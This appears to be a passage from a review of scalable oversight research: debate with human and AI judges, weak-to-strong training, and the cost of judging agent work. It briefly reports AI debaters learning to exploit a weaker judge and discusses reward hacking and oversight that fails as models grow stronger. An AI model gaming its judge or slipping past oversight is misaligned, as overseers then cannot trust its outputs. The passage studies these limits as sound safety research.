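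Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why their initial accuracy was below 50%. Debate corrected many of their mistakes but raised accuracy to only about 58%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%. When participants instead answered a related question that the debate had not covered, the improvement was not statistically significant.

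Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This inconsistency is a practical problem because most of the judges in a large training run would have to be AI models.

Debate has also begun to show results in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others as the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard AI feedback. In another 2026 study, by Wells and others, training against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

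The most direct evidence on whether oversight can keep up comes from a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, summarised by Elasky and colleagues. Engels's team compared four oversight games and rated the models' abilities much as chess players are rated. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate succeeded most often. But success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

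### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training uses feedback from a weaker judge and relies on the stronger model to generalise beyond that judge's mistakes. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) describes the aim as finding methods that supervise stronger models better than RLHF does, then measuring where they fail. It estimated that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers were working on this.

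*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proposes that the strong model already has useful features from pretraining, and that a weaker teacher's labels draw out the ones the task needs. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that developers have to stop training early, before the strong model starts copying the teacher's errors.

As with human labellers, a weak teacher's systematic mistakes are more dangerous than its random ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training feedback contains errors with a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable agent is guaranteed to generalise in an undesirable way.

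Elasky and colleagues cite earlier experiments as showing that supervision by a weak model can bring out a stronger model's abilities. This is encouraging for tasks where the strong model's concept of success matches what people want. It is weaker evidence about values, where the labels may again match what the teacher approves of more closely than what is good.

### When judging is easier than producing

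Some of the best evidence for reward learning shows that a behavior can be easier to judge than to specify. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and it produced a less elegant backflip than under an hour of human feedback did. This doesn't show that judging is easier than producing, which defenders of reward learning often claim. To supervise a more capable model, people also have to judge work that they could not do themselves.

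Judges can evaluate work from more capable models when the work contains the evidence needed to check it. In Elasky and colleagues' puzzles, for example, a judge can test a proposed rule against the worked examples. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of these puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, but a critic's help raised Flash's score as a judge by 14 points.

Judging gets harder when checking an answer takes longer than the judge has. Even before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged more than 40% of two-choice questions when they had three minutes to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. They misjudged 31% of the programs. The faults Chandna and colleagues found in the training matter less for these figures, because the evaluators did have the passages.

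Even specialists need a lot of time to judge long tasks done by AI agents. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for agents that operate computers, three computer science graduate students independently checked each recorded run that passed an initial filter, and experienced researchers settled their disagreements. The checking took about 800 hours. A developer could check a test set this way, but not every attempt in a large training run.

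In other cases the judge lacks information, and greater skill would not help. The restaurant customer would need to see the reservation system, just as the people watching the robot needed a better sense of depth. Developers can sometimes supply the missing information by recording more of what an agent does, but not when the evidence does not exist yet, as with advice whose effects take years to appear.

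Elasky and colleagues found that whether debate helped depended on whether the critic could judge solutions better than the judge could, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. The difference between the critic's ability to solve problems and its ability to judge solutions did not predict whether debate would help. Developers can measure both factors on problems with known answers. They most need a learned reward for tasks without known answers, but to measure the factors there, they would first have to find another judge they could trust to score the results.
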